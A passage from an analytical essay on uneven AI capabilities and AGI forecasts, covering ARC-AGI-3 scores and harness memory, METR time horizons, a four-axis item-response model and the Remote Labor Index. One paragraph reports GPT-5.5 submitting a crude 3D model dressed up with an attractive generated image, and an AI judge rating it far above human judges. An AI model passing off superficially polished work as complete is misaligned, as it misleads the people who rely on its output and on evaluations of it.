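Version 2's puzzles take people ten times as long as version 1's, so even a general system would probably do worse on them. But the drop in models' scores may also reflect a failure to generalise. Before the release, Chollet predicted that o3 might score below 30% on version 2, while a smart person would still get over 95% without training. If he was right about people, the extra difficulty affected models far more than people.

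### How scores on version 3 rose within a year

Models made no progress on version 3 in its first weeks. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18% at the start of May. By July the best verified score was 7.78%, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A harness is the software that passes the game's state to the model and carries out the model's moves. Claude Opus 5 then quadrupled the record, the news site The Decoder reports. The September scores in the table below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores come from Faisal.

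| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness with the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

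The difference between the last two columns comes mostly from memory. OpenAI found that July's standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much.

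OpenAI has an interest in a method that raises its own scores, but The Decoder reports that Chollet accepted the settings as fair because they weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them. ARC Prize now reports results with and without these settings. It keeps the standard harness because it thinks a future AGI should manage with only the notes it chooses to write. That is a demanding condition, since human players could remember their thoughts from one move to the next.

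Much of the apparent inability to learn a new game therefore came from not remembering recent thinking, and a fairly simple remedy worked for models from two companies. This fits the gaps reading well, but the remedy does not give a model lasting memory.

Memory also doesn't explain all of the progress. GPT-5.6 Sol still scored below the average tester with its memory restored, whereas GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people even when they won, but Astra didn't. Its best run still cost about $340 a game, while human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they solved.

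It is harder to judge whether this was general improvement. The private games use different mechanics from the public ones, so Astra can't have relied on practising the public games alone, but its developers may have trained it on other, similar games. Help tailored to particular games can give misleading results. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on other games. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

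Zeng and colleagues reached about 99% on all the public games in July, without changing any model's weights. Their harness has the model write the rules of a game as a program, check its predictions against what happens, and use the program to plan. The public games are easier than the private ones, and they reran low-scoring games with another model or setting and kept the better result. Even so, models that seemed unable to play had most of the necessary abilities two months before Astra's release.

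ARC Prize calls Astra a major advance but does not call it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do. ARC Prize plans to release a fourth version of its benchmark early in 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

### Reading analogue clocks

ClockBench tests whether models can tell the time from pictures of clocks. When it appeared in September 2025, the best model read about 13% of the clocks correctly. In the AI Index Report 2026, the best score is 50.1%, against about 90% for people. The gap between models and people roughly halved, from 77 points to 40. Models released since that report may well do better.

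Targeted training could easily close the gap in reading clocks, because a program can draw millions of clock faces with known times. A score of 90% next year would therefore show little by itself. Testing the same model on pressure gauges, kitchen scales and compasses would be more informative, since they also require reading a pointer against a dial. Whether those scores rose too would show if the model had learned to read pointers in general or only clocks.

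The longer history of visual failures gives little reason to expect such transfer. *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner's October 2025 talk, describes models from a year earlier that answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions but struggled to say whether two lines crossed once or twice. Clocks were the well-known example a year later, and coffee mugs in November 2026. Perhaps developers fixed each failure without improving the underlying ability, or perhaps that ability is improving slowly and people keep finding tasks that are still beyond it. Testing one series of models on all three tasks would help to tell which.

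### Playing Pokémon with different amounts of help

Early in 2026, Todd listed finishing a Pokémon game among the things that frontier models still could not do, although children regularly do it. These games take tens of hours, and the player has to explore a large map, train a team of creatures and keep track of what to do next. OpenAI reports that by July, GPT-5.6 Sol had finished *Pokémon FireRed* using only images of the screen.

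When the gap closed depends on how much help the model is allowed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had already finished *Pokémon Blue* in May 2025, but its harness read the layout of the surroundings from the game's memory, gave it to the model as text, and included separate routines for finding a path. With that help, the model didn't have to recognise walls and doors in a picture, which models tend to do poorly. Todd was therefore right about unaided play, though it was also correct to say in 2025 that a model had beaten Pokémon.

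Pokémon is a poor test of novelty, because many online guides explain where to go and which creatures to train. Finishing it mostly shows that a model can pursue a goal over thousands of steps without losing track. Other games are a better test of whether this ability carries over. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol also completed a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ended, though a model could have learned a lot about the first game in the series.

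The same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks, but scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Before OpenAI examined the harness, the low score looked like a striking failure to transfer skill from one set of games to another. The test conditions caused part of that failure, which is a good reason to run the checks for a missing ability before counting a failure as evidence about transfer.

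### The dispute over what the record shows

People who expect the remaining gaps to close soon can point to how quickly models came to score well on each version of ARC-AGI. It took about five years for version 1, no more than 21 months for version 2, and less than six months for version 3 with the providers' memory features. In July 2026, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* raised the possibility that the low scores on version 3 were "just a fleeting artifact". Two months later, Astra got almost full marks on that version.

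Sceptics reply that solved benchmarks cover only small parts of a much larger space of tasks. They say that developers improve models on the tasks they can see, and that the models fail again when a task changes modestly. The foundation's paper similarly argues that models reason well only where they have enough knowledge of the subject and exact feedback on their answers, whereas people's reasoning is not tied to subjects in this way. If so, each new version of ARC-AGI would expose the same weakness.

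*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) provides some support for the sceptics. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. One of the six was GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

But version 3 of ARC-AGI requires a model to explore, find a goal and remember what has happened, none of which version 1 required. A model could therefore fail at version 3 for a reason unrelated to its earlier failures, and the effect of the memory settings shows that this partly happened. Astra's efficiency on private games also fits poorly with the claim that one weakness keeps coming back.

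The speed of the recent gains may reflect faster progress in general ability, but far more people are also working on these particular tests. In 2026, 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries to the two ARC competitions. The Decoder reports that one observer thought a puzzle-solving system from the company Poetiq might not transfer to real applications. Poetiq answered that the solver was specialised but that the broader system behind it was meant for general use.

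The record of closing gaps is also biased, because a dated series of scores requires a benchmark with a scoring rule. The gaps we can watch closing are therefore mostly ones that developers can turn into verifiable rewards. Nobody has a series of scores for whether a model notices that its website is joyless. The claim that "every named gap closes within a year or two" may be roughly true of gaps that a computer can score, but that would be little evidence about the others.

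### Toner's reasons for expecting unevenness to last

Toner, who works at Georgetown University's policy research centre CSET, expects AI to keep getting better while remaining bad at some important things. She does not think this means progress will be slow or uneventful. She accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at everything, but argues that the order in which abilities arrive, and the time between them, could matter a great deal. She gives four reasons why the unevenness might last.

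Some work is hard to verify. A business strategy can take years to succeed or fail, and even arranging summer camps for several children has no obvious score. Karpathy would have a panel of models judge such work. Others expect AI to automate AI research and then fix its remaining weaknesses, which Toner considers possible. Automated research might produce a better way to learn from few examples, but it could not speed up the results of a five-year business plan.

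A model may also lack the context that a job depends on. Programmers can provide it by pasting a code base into the model's input, but one of Toner's colleagues manages grants through several awkward university websites, with partly outdated guidance, and needs to know whom to call when something goes wrong. A model that operates a computer could visit those websites and keep notes, and the results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that good notes help a lot. But those games contain everything needed to win them, whereas Toner's colleague relies on a lot of information that only other people have. Toner also suspects that a system built for one university would have to be rebuilt for the next.

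In some settings, opponents try to make the model fail. A research group using AI doesn't have this problem, but a shop open to the public does, and an army has it much worse. I think being easy to trick limits what a model is able to do, not just where people can use it, because seeing through a trick is an ability too, and a trick that works on one copy of a model will usually work on all of them.

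The last reason is physical work. It is the easiest to set aside, because most definitions of AGI cover only cognitive tasks, but Toner argues that the boundary between cognitive and physical work is unclear. A senior chemist advising a younger one by video call is doing a remote, cognitive task, but the advice draws on decades of building and repairing equipment by hand.

Models struggle with missing context, opponents and a lack of physical experience mostly because of the nature of the work, and only partly because of how a network learns. They could therefore remain uneven in practice even if the gaps reading is right about their underlying abilities.

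### Why there is always a list of current failures

People look for failures and publish the ones they find, but they rarely publish simple successes, such as a model counting mugs correctly. Humanity's First Exam, Google DeepMind's exam of elementary questions, started from questions that at least one of five reference models had got wrong. There will therefore be a list of recent failures as long as models fail at anything, and its length depends on both how good the models are and how many people are looking.

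Suppose a model fails at a share f of all easy tasks, and a tester tries them at random. The tester will need 1/f attempts on average to find one failure, and 100/f to find a hundred.

| Share of easy tasks failed | Average attempts to find one failure | Attempts to find 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

All three models end up with a list of a hundred embarrassing mistakes, and a reader could not tell the models apart from their lists. At a minute per attempt, the first list takes about 17 hours to compile, while the last takes one person more than eight years of full-time work. But if a million users each try one easy task a day, even the best of the three models will make 100 new mistakes daily.

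Real testers try the kinds of task on which models have failed before, rather than choosing at random, so they find failures much faster than the table suggests. This makes the length of a list even less informative.

Reports of success have the opposite bias, because companies publicise the gaps they have closed. The differences between a list of recent failures and a list of recent breakthroughs mostly reflect the different interests of the people reporting them.

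### Measuring effort and transfer instead

A better measure is how much work it takes to find a new failure. A group of testers could spend the same number of hours on each new generation of models, writing new questions that ordinary people answer reliably. They would count a failure only if the model repeated it on most attempts, and would also report the questions it got right. If the number of failures found per hour fell from one generation to the next, easily found failures would be getting rarer.

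This measure ends at Chollet's own criterion. He wrote in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when creating tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI "becomes simply impossible". By that criterion AGI has not arrived, but making a whole benchmark of such tasks now takes a great deal of work. For version 3 of ARC-AGI, the foundation set up a game studio, wrote its own game engine and tested 414 candidate games on 486 people. Part of that work went into making the games fair and reliable, so not all of it reflects how good the models were.

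Single failures are still easy to find. The question about driving to the car wash is one sentence long, and anyone could have thought of it. But many such failures are occasional, and a model that answers wrongly one time in twenty has a different problem from one that always does. Elorian's bookshelf, which three models misjudged on every attempt, is more worrying than a longer list of occasional errors.

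The other measure is how far a fix transfers. When developers train a model to overcome a failure, they could leave some related tasks out of the training and test the model on them before and after. Suppose training on clocks raises a model's score at reading them from 50% to 90%, and its score at reading pressure gauges from 40% to 44%. The gauge score rose 4 points and the clock score rose 40, so a tenth of the improvement carried over. If the gauge score had reached 70%, three quarters of the improvement would have carried over.

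The choice of related tasks affects the result, since gauges are more like clocks than maps are. Testers should include tasks with varying degrees of similarity to clock reading and report how quickly the gains fade as the similarity decreases. If the gains faded as soon as a task looked unfamiliar, that would favour the different-competence reading. Recalculating Morris and colleagues' jaggedness index for each generation of models could show whether their abilities were becoming more even overall, but only if the index included some tasks that nobody had been training models to do.

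Companies rarely publish results of this kind, so the evidence comes from cases where someone happened to test more than one task. Keeping a model's reasoning between moves helped across a set of unfamiliar games. The harness built around three games helped greatly with a fourth but not at all with a fifth. Both changed the software around the model, so neither shows how much training on one visual task, such as reading clocks, improves performance on others.

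## Turning an uneven profile into an estimate of distance

Some gaps close within months and others stay open for years, so an estimate of how far models are from general intelligence has to summarise the whole profile. This requires a unit, such as points on a scale, a number of missing abilities, or years. It also requires a rule for combining abilities, which greatly affects the estimate. GPT-5's average on the Hendrycks test was 57%, but its lowest score for any ability was zero.

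### The problem with units

*General capability*, a forum essay, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal-sized units. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets 4. Similarly, the step from an IQ of 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number for each AI model, has a similar problem.

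Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the Epoch index, and GPT-5 scores 150. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall, 170 for mathematics alone and 164 for software engineering. Astra is 16 points ahead of GPT-5 overall, while its mathematics and software engineering scores are only six points apart. But the index doesn't include people, so these figures don't show how many points Astra is below human level, or whether it has already passed it.

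Nobody can measure a distance in years directly, so a forecaster has to start from points or from a list of gaps and assume a speed. Years still look like a better unit because they are all the same length.

### The four-axis model

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added people to the scale by treating nine groups, or "human tiers", as test-takers alongside the AI models. It used published human scores on the same benchmarks. The tiers include average people, skilled generalists (such as people with a PhD in another subject), domain experts, committees of experts, and top performers.

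The lab's first approach, a single scale of ability, couldn't fit the full set of scores. On such a scale, a test-taker with more ability should do better on every benchmark, apart from chance. Average people scored 99.9% on VPCT, a set of visual puzzles that were hard for AI models. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, however, skilled people from other fields scored 22%, worse than guessing among four options, while the best AI model scored 94.6%. The scale would have to place people above the models to explain the puzzle scores and below them to explain the science scores. It worked when the lab left out eight benchmarks that people find easy, but this removed much of the unevenness the lab needed to measure.

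In September 2026 the lab put those benchmarks back and gave each test-taker four abilities instead of one. It used item response theory, a method from psychology that estimates the abilities of test-takers and the difficulty of tests at the same time. In symbols, the expected score of a test-taker on a benchmark is:

expected score = c + (1 − c) × S(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − b)

S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

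The four θs are the test-taker's abilities, and the four a's are positive weights for how much the benchmark draws on each. The difficulty b is the weighted sum of abilities at which a test-taker should score halfway between guessing and full marks. S is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and c is the score from guessing alone, which is 0.25 on an exam with four options per question. On that exam, a test-taker whose weighted sum equals b should score 62.5%, one who is 2 above it 91%, and one who is 2 below it 34%.

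Like an arithmetic mean, this sum lets a strength make up for a weakness. Suppose a benchmark gives a weight of 1 to each of two abilities. A test-taker with abilities of 3 and −1 then has the same sum, and so the same expected score, as one with 1 and 1. If the task needed both abilities at once, it would make more sense to put each through its own curve and multiply the results. With no guessing and a difficulty of zero, the uneven test-taker would then score 26% and the even one 53%. The lab tried a version that multiplies, but the calculation did not converge. It kept the sum, so we can't use its results to estimate how much a single weakness would hurt a system's performance on tasks that need every ability at once.

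The lab named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most. The table shows where the lab placed the best AI models at the end of August 2026.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models compared with people | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-1 and 2, VPCT | Above average people, near skilled generalists | Domain experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
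| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, chemistry and biology tests | Probably above all nine tiers | Already passed |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | Level with skilled generalists | Committees of domain experts by mid-2027 |
| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, because nobody has run these tests on recent models | None |

The lab concludes that the science benchmarks reward recall across a whole field more than the ability to do research. Every AI model since 2023 is above the human tiers on the science axis, including models that no scientist would have relied on for research. On one chemistry test, the best AI model scored 81%, while experts with a PhD in the field scored 43%.

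The lab estimated the dates by taking the best AI model at each point in time and assuming that the record would keep rising at the pace of the previous 18 months. If general intelligence meant reaching the domain expert level on every axis, the date would depend only on the slowest axis.

### How much the four-axis estimates depend on assumptions

The lab had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, about six per test-taker. With so little data, repeated runs of the calculation found different sets of axes. The lab therefore assumed that domain experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and committees at least as good as their members. It also assumed that each new AI model tends to improve on its predecessor, though the data can override this assumption. With both assumptions, all the runs found the same four axes, which predicted left-out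 scores far better than a single scale did. This is good evidence that one number isn't enough to describe a test-taker's abilities, but weaker evidence for where any particular group of people falls on the axes.

The estimate for domain experts on abstract puzzles shows the problem. The lab's list of human scores has none from domain experts on the three puzzle benchmarks that define the axis. Their place on it comes largely from the assumption that they can't be worse than skilled generalists. That may be true of a chemist solving coloured-grid puzzles, but it gives little information about how well the chemist would do. The forecast that AI models will overtake domain experts in spring 2027 is therefore not based on any measurement of those experts' skill at these puzzles.

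The ten runs also gave conflicting results. Six placed the best AI models above average people on abstract puzzles. The other four placed them below average people on those puzzles, but projected that they would soon overtake every human tier on agentic work. Both versions fit the scores equally well. Even in the six-run version, the 95% ranges for the dates extend several years beyond the central estimates.

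Newer results could also move the dates. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, published within weeks of the forecast, would probably move the puzzle dates earlier. Such results would not help to date abilities that none of the axes covers, such as long-term memory.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a more intuitive unit, the time a task takes a person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR's researchers pay skilled professionals to do software tasks and record how long they take. They give the same tasks to an AI model and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is one half. It measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works, which is usually several times less than the human time.

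A horizon averages over an uneven profile. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So for much of the work near its horizon, the outcome depended on the task rather than on luck.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the leading time horizon had grown to about a working week, reached by GPT-6 Astra, and was doubling every 3.6 months. METR's previous task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

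Time horizons also measure progress unevenly. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Uncertainty about the exact horizon has a fairly small effect on the estimated dates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but hardly changed the doubling time. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the current pace. Whether the trend applies to other kinds of work matters much more.

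METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Its original tasks have clear instructions and an automatic check, and need no knowledge of an employer's earlier projects. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks in METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of these tasks, models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. But there are too few of these tasks to extrapolate from.

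Companies' own records show much shorter horizons on everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Faisal reports Naam's results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. METR's trend gives estimates 33 and 41 times longer for the same models.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If horizons on everyday work doubled every 3.6 months, as benchmark horizons do, they would reach today's benchmark figures in 18 months. Naam's more important claim is that they are growing more slowly than that. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much less between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. If he is right, the lag is getting longer.

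An 80% threshold may be flawed for this purpose, because employees sometimes ask for things that can't be done or leave out information the model needs. If more than a fifth of requests at every length were like this, even a perfect model would never reach 80%, and its horizon would be zero. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his argument. Employees probably also hand over harder work as models improve, which would make progress look slower than it is.

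OpenAI's figures also vary widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) uses data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) to report that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. So even within one company's AI research, no single time horizon describes what a model can do.

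### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests a much wider range of work. Its 240 real freelance projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, and took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*). Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

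Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate was 2.5% when the index came out and that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% less than a year later. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Part of the rise came from better software around the models, including a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. Newer models would probably do better.

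The Center for AI Safety found that AI models were no less likely to succeed at projects that had taken people longer, so a time horizon has no clear meaning on this kind of work. The models still can't transcribe music, which can be quick for a professional, but they finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. The average project took a person about 25 hours, which is shorter than the working week that Faisal gives as GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's tasks, but that doesn't mean Astra would finish half of the projects.

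An automation rate is also hard to convert into years. The next table extrapolates the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% in three ways. One period is the time this rise took, less than a year. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

| What stays the same in each period | Periods until 50% | Periods until 90% |
|---|---|---|
| The number of percentage points gained | 2.6 | 5.6 |
| The factor by which the odds rise | 0.8 | 1.9 |
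| The factor by which the rate itself rises | 0.6 | 0.9 |

All three lines pass through the same two results, but one takes six times as long as another to reach 90%. The trend in the last row can't continue for long, because a rate can't exceed 100%. Constant growth in the odds is the usual assumption for scores that start near zero and level off near the top, and the S-shaped curve in the four-axis model also implies it if ability rises steadily. However, two results are too few to test the assumption.

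Reaching 90% would not mean that AI could replace 90% of freelancers. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well-defined and fairly self-contained. Freelancers often help clients decide what to commission and write it down, but in these projects that work has already been done.

### Ten gaps that each take a year

A forecaster can also count missing abilities and estimate how long each will take to fix. Suppose there are ten gaps that close independently, each after one year on average. Suppose also that the waiting times follow an exponential distribution, so an open gap is equally likely to close in the next month however long it has been open.

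It is tempting to answer that all ten will be closed in about a year. But general intelligence, on the strict view, arrives only when the last gap closes. With ten gaps open, closures come ten times as often as with one, so the first takes a tenth of a year on average. Nine gaps are then left, and the next closure takes a ninth of a year. Continuing in this way gives:

average time until the last gap closes = 1/10 + 1/9 + 1/8 + … + 1/2 + 1 = 2.9 years

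Five of the ten gaps close in the first eight months, nine close within two years, and the last takes another year. All ten were equally hard, and one of them had to be last. An observer at that point might well decide, wrongly, that the last ability was a special obstacle and that the earlier successes had been the easy ones.

Now suppose that all ten gaps have the same cause, and that fixing it should take developers a year on average. The gaps then close together, and any delay in the fix keeps all ten open.

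| | Ten independent gaps | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average time until all are closed | 2.9 years | 1 year |
| Chance that all are closed within one year | 1% | 63% |
| Time by which all are closed with 90% probability | 4.6 years | 2.3 years |

A shared cause therefore shortens the wait if the common problem is no harder to solve than a single gap would have been. But a forecaster who has watched several separate gaps close can estimate from experience how fast the next ones will close, whereas nobody has experience of how long the common problem takes to solve. If it takes ten years instead of one, all the gaps it causes will stay open that long.

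The number of gaps matters little when they are independent. With twenty gaps instead of ten, the average wait rises just from 2.9 to 3.6 years, so leaving a few off the list is a serious mistake only if one of them is slow. If nine gaps take a year on average and the tenth takes five, the average wait is 5.7 years. I would therefore put more effort into finding the slowest gap than into completing the list.

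Real gaps are probably somewhere between the two cases. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers of how well AI performed on over 6,000 work tasks. They found that performance mostly improves continuously and broadly, with little sign of sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks. This makes it unlikely that the gaps are completely independent. But the study included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so the finding doesn't cover vision or long-term memory, which are among the most likely to be separate gaps.

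### Why forecasters draw different dates from the same profile

The forecasters who disagree most about when general intelligence will arrive often agree about what current models can and can't do. They differ on whether models that could do AI research would be able to close the remaining gaps.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes shortening his estimate in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

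Patel draws much of his argument from mathematics. He accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that AI has shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or open up new fields, but observes that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. The limitation matters in mathematics because mathematicians want understanding as well as proofs. AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better, and they can measure that. Patel therefore expects AI that is good at solving problems but poor at posing them to be more useful in AI research than in mathematics.

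The argument then has to explain how automating AI research would lead to AI that can do everything else. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) describes GPT-6 as still a narrow intelligence that can't edit his videos, and says that AI is currently worse than people at almost everything. But improvements to learning methods tend to be general. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it also worked well for producing text and images. GPT-6 does almost everything better than GPT-3. If automated research made that much progress in a single year, Patel thinks the result would soon be as general as people are.

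Cindy Wu objected that a measure has to exist before anyone can improve on it, and that turning vague goals into measures that can't be gamed is most of the work. Patel replied with several candidates, such as how well a model predicts unseen text and how quickly it masters a new video game. These measure some general abilities well, but the Remote Labor Index illustrates Wu's worry. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human ones and adjusted it until it agreed with them about older models. The AI judge then gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, almost three times the rate from human judges. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had delivered a crude 3D model with an attractive picture from an image generator, and a judge had to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch. Training models against such a judge would risk producing more fake pictures.

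In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the probability that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 at more than 50%. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts it at around 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

Their main disagreement is about what happens when AI does the research but the supply of computing power and real-world data stays roughly fixed. Kokotajlo expects progress to speed up greatly and weaknesses, such as models' need for large amounts of data, to "melt away relatively quickly". This amounts to expecting one development to close all ten gaps. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence for such a long feedback loop. He does expect models to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store by 2027, so he isn't sceptical about AI in general.

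Kokotajlo's group bases its dates partly on how fast research is already accelerating. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, and attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4%. They now expect AI that a company would prefer to its whole human research staff to arrive in 2027, and give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

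The estimate behind this is rough, since METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. It also concerns well-specified tasks, which models already did well. A company can improve its models' strongest abilities twice as fast without improving their weakest ones at the same rate.

Nathan Lambert (2026) expects something close to this in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. Lambert, who writes about training language models, thinks AI will be superhuman at engineering large computing clusters within a few years. He also finds it reasonable that AI will automate research on pretraining in two to three years, at least on the architecture and data of the current kind of model. His date for that part of AI research is not far from Patel's. But he expects the gains to be mainly cheaper models and faster experiments, and doesn't think they will make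 the models "dramatically different in nature". AI might then have no economically valuable superhuman abilities outside mathematics and coding.

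## Weighing the two readings against each other

How soon someone expects general intelligence depends partly on whether they think today's models already have most of it. Scholars have argued both sides, some before the results of autumn 2026. Those results strengthen the gaps reading in mathematics, physics and games but hardly affect a narrower version of the different-competence reading.

### The argument that models already have general intelligence

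In a February 2026 comment in Nature, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argue that current language models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. Johnson, describing the comment for the university, quotes Chen's complaint that people expect AGI to know everything and solve every problem, which no individual human can do.

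Chen and colleagues judge models much as people judge each other, by looking for evidence at increasingly demanding levels. The first level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a test reported in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The second level requires gold-medal performance at an academic olympiad, PhD-level problem solving in several subjects, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues place leading models at the second level.

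Results since February have strengthened the case. The proofs of 2026 go well beyond olympiad problems, though they may not be revolutionary in Chen and colleagues' sense, because they answer questions that mathematicians had already posed. Faisal reports that the organisers of the ARC Prize think these proofs and the games of ARC-AGI-3 draw on the same abilities, namely working out a goal, planning, remembering and exploring. If they are right, one set of abilities helps with two very different kinds of task, as the gaps reading predicts. However, they add the condition that someone must first have stated the problem formally.

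Chen and colleagues are also right that people often hold machines to a standard that no individual meets. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), for example, reports that the two people who tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%, though together they solved all of them.

But the comparison with people's gaps has a weakness. An adult who can't speak Finnish can usually learn it with practice. A model that misjudges whether two books fit on a shelf is failing at something that needs no specialised training, and if a user corrects it, the correction is lost when the conversation ends. Nobody has every skill, but that doesn't show that general intelligence is possible without the ability to learn new ones.

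The comment's answer to the objection that models have no bodies is weaker still. Chen and colleagues point to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. But Hawking became ill at about 21, after a childhood of walking, climbing and handling things. His case shows that a person can keep general intelligence after losing most movement, but not that a system could acquire it without ever having a body.

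In *AI and the human mind*, a reply that Nature also published, Vannacci (2026) objects to judging people and models by their outputs alone. Vannacci argues that intelligence is the only available explanation for human behaviour, because nobody fully understands how the mind produces it. A language model's behaviour has another explanation, because its designers know that it works by statistically predicting the next token. Vannacci thinks this explanation is sufficient, and would call a system intelligent only if its known mechanism could not fully account for what it does.

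If knowing how a system works ruled out intelligence, people might no longer count as intelligent once neuroscientists worked out how the brain functions. Vannacci could answer that the concept of intelligence comes from people and so must apply to them. That would exempt people, but it doesn't show why a known mechanism should rule out intelligence in anything else. The mechanism also doesn't explain why a model solves one problem and fails at another, which is what the two readings disagree about. Bergen says researchers built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

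### Mollick's "Jagged AGI"

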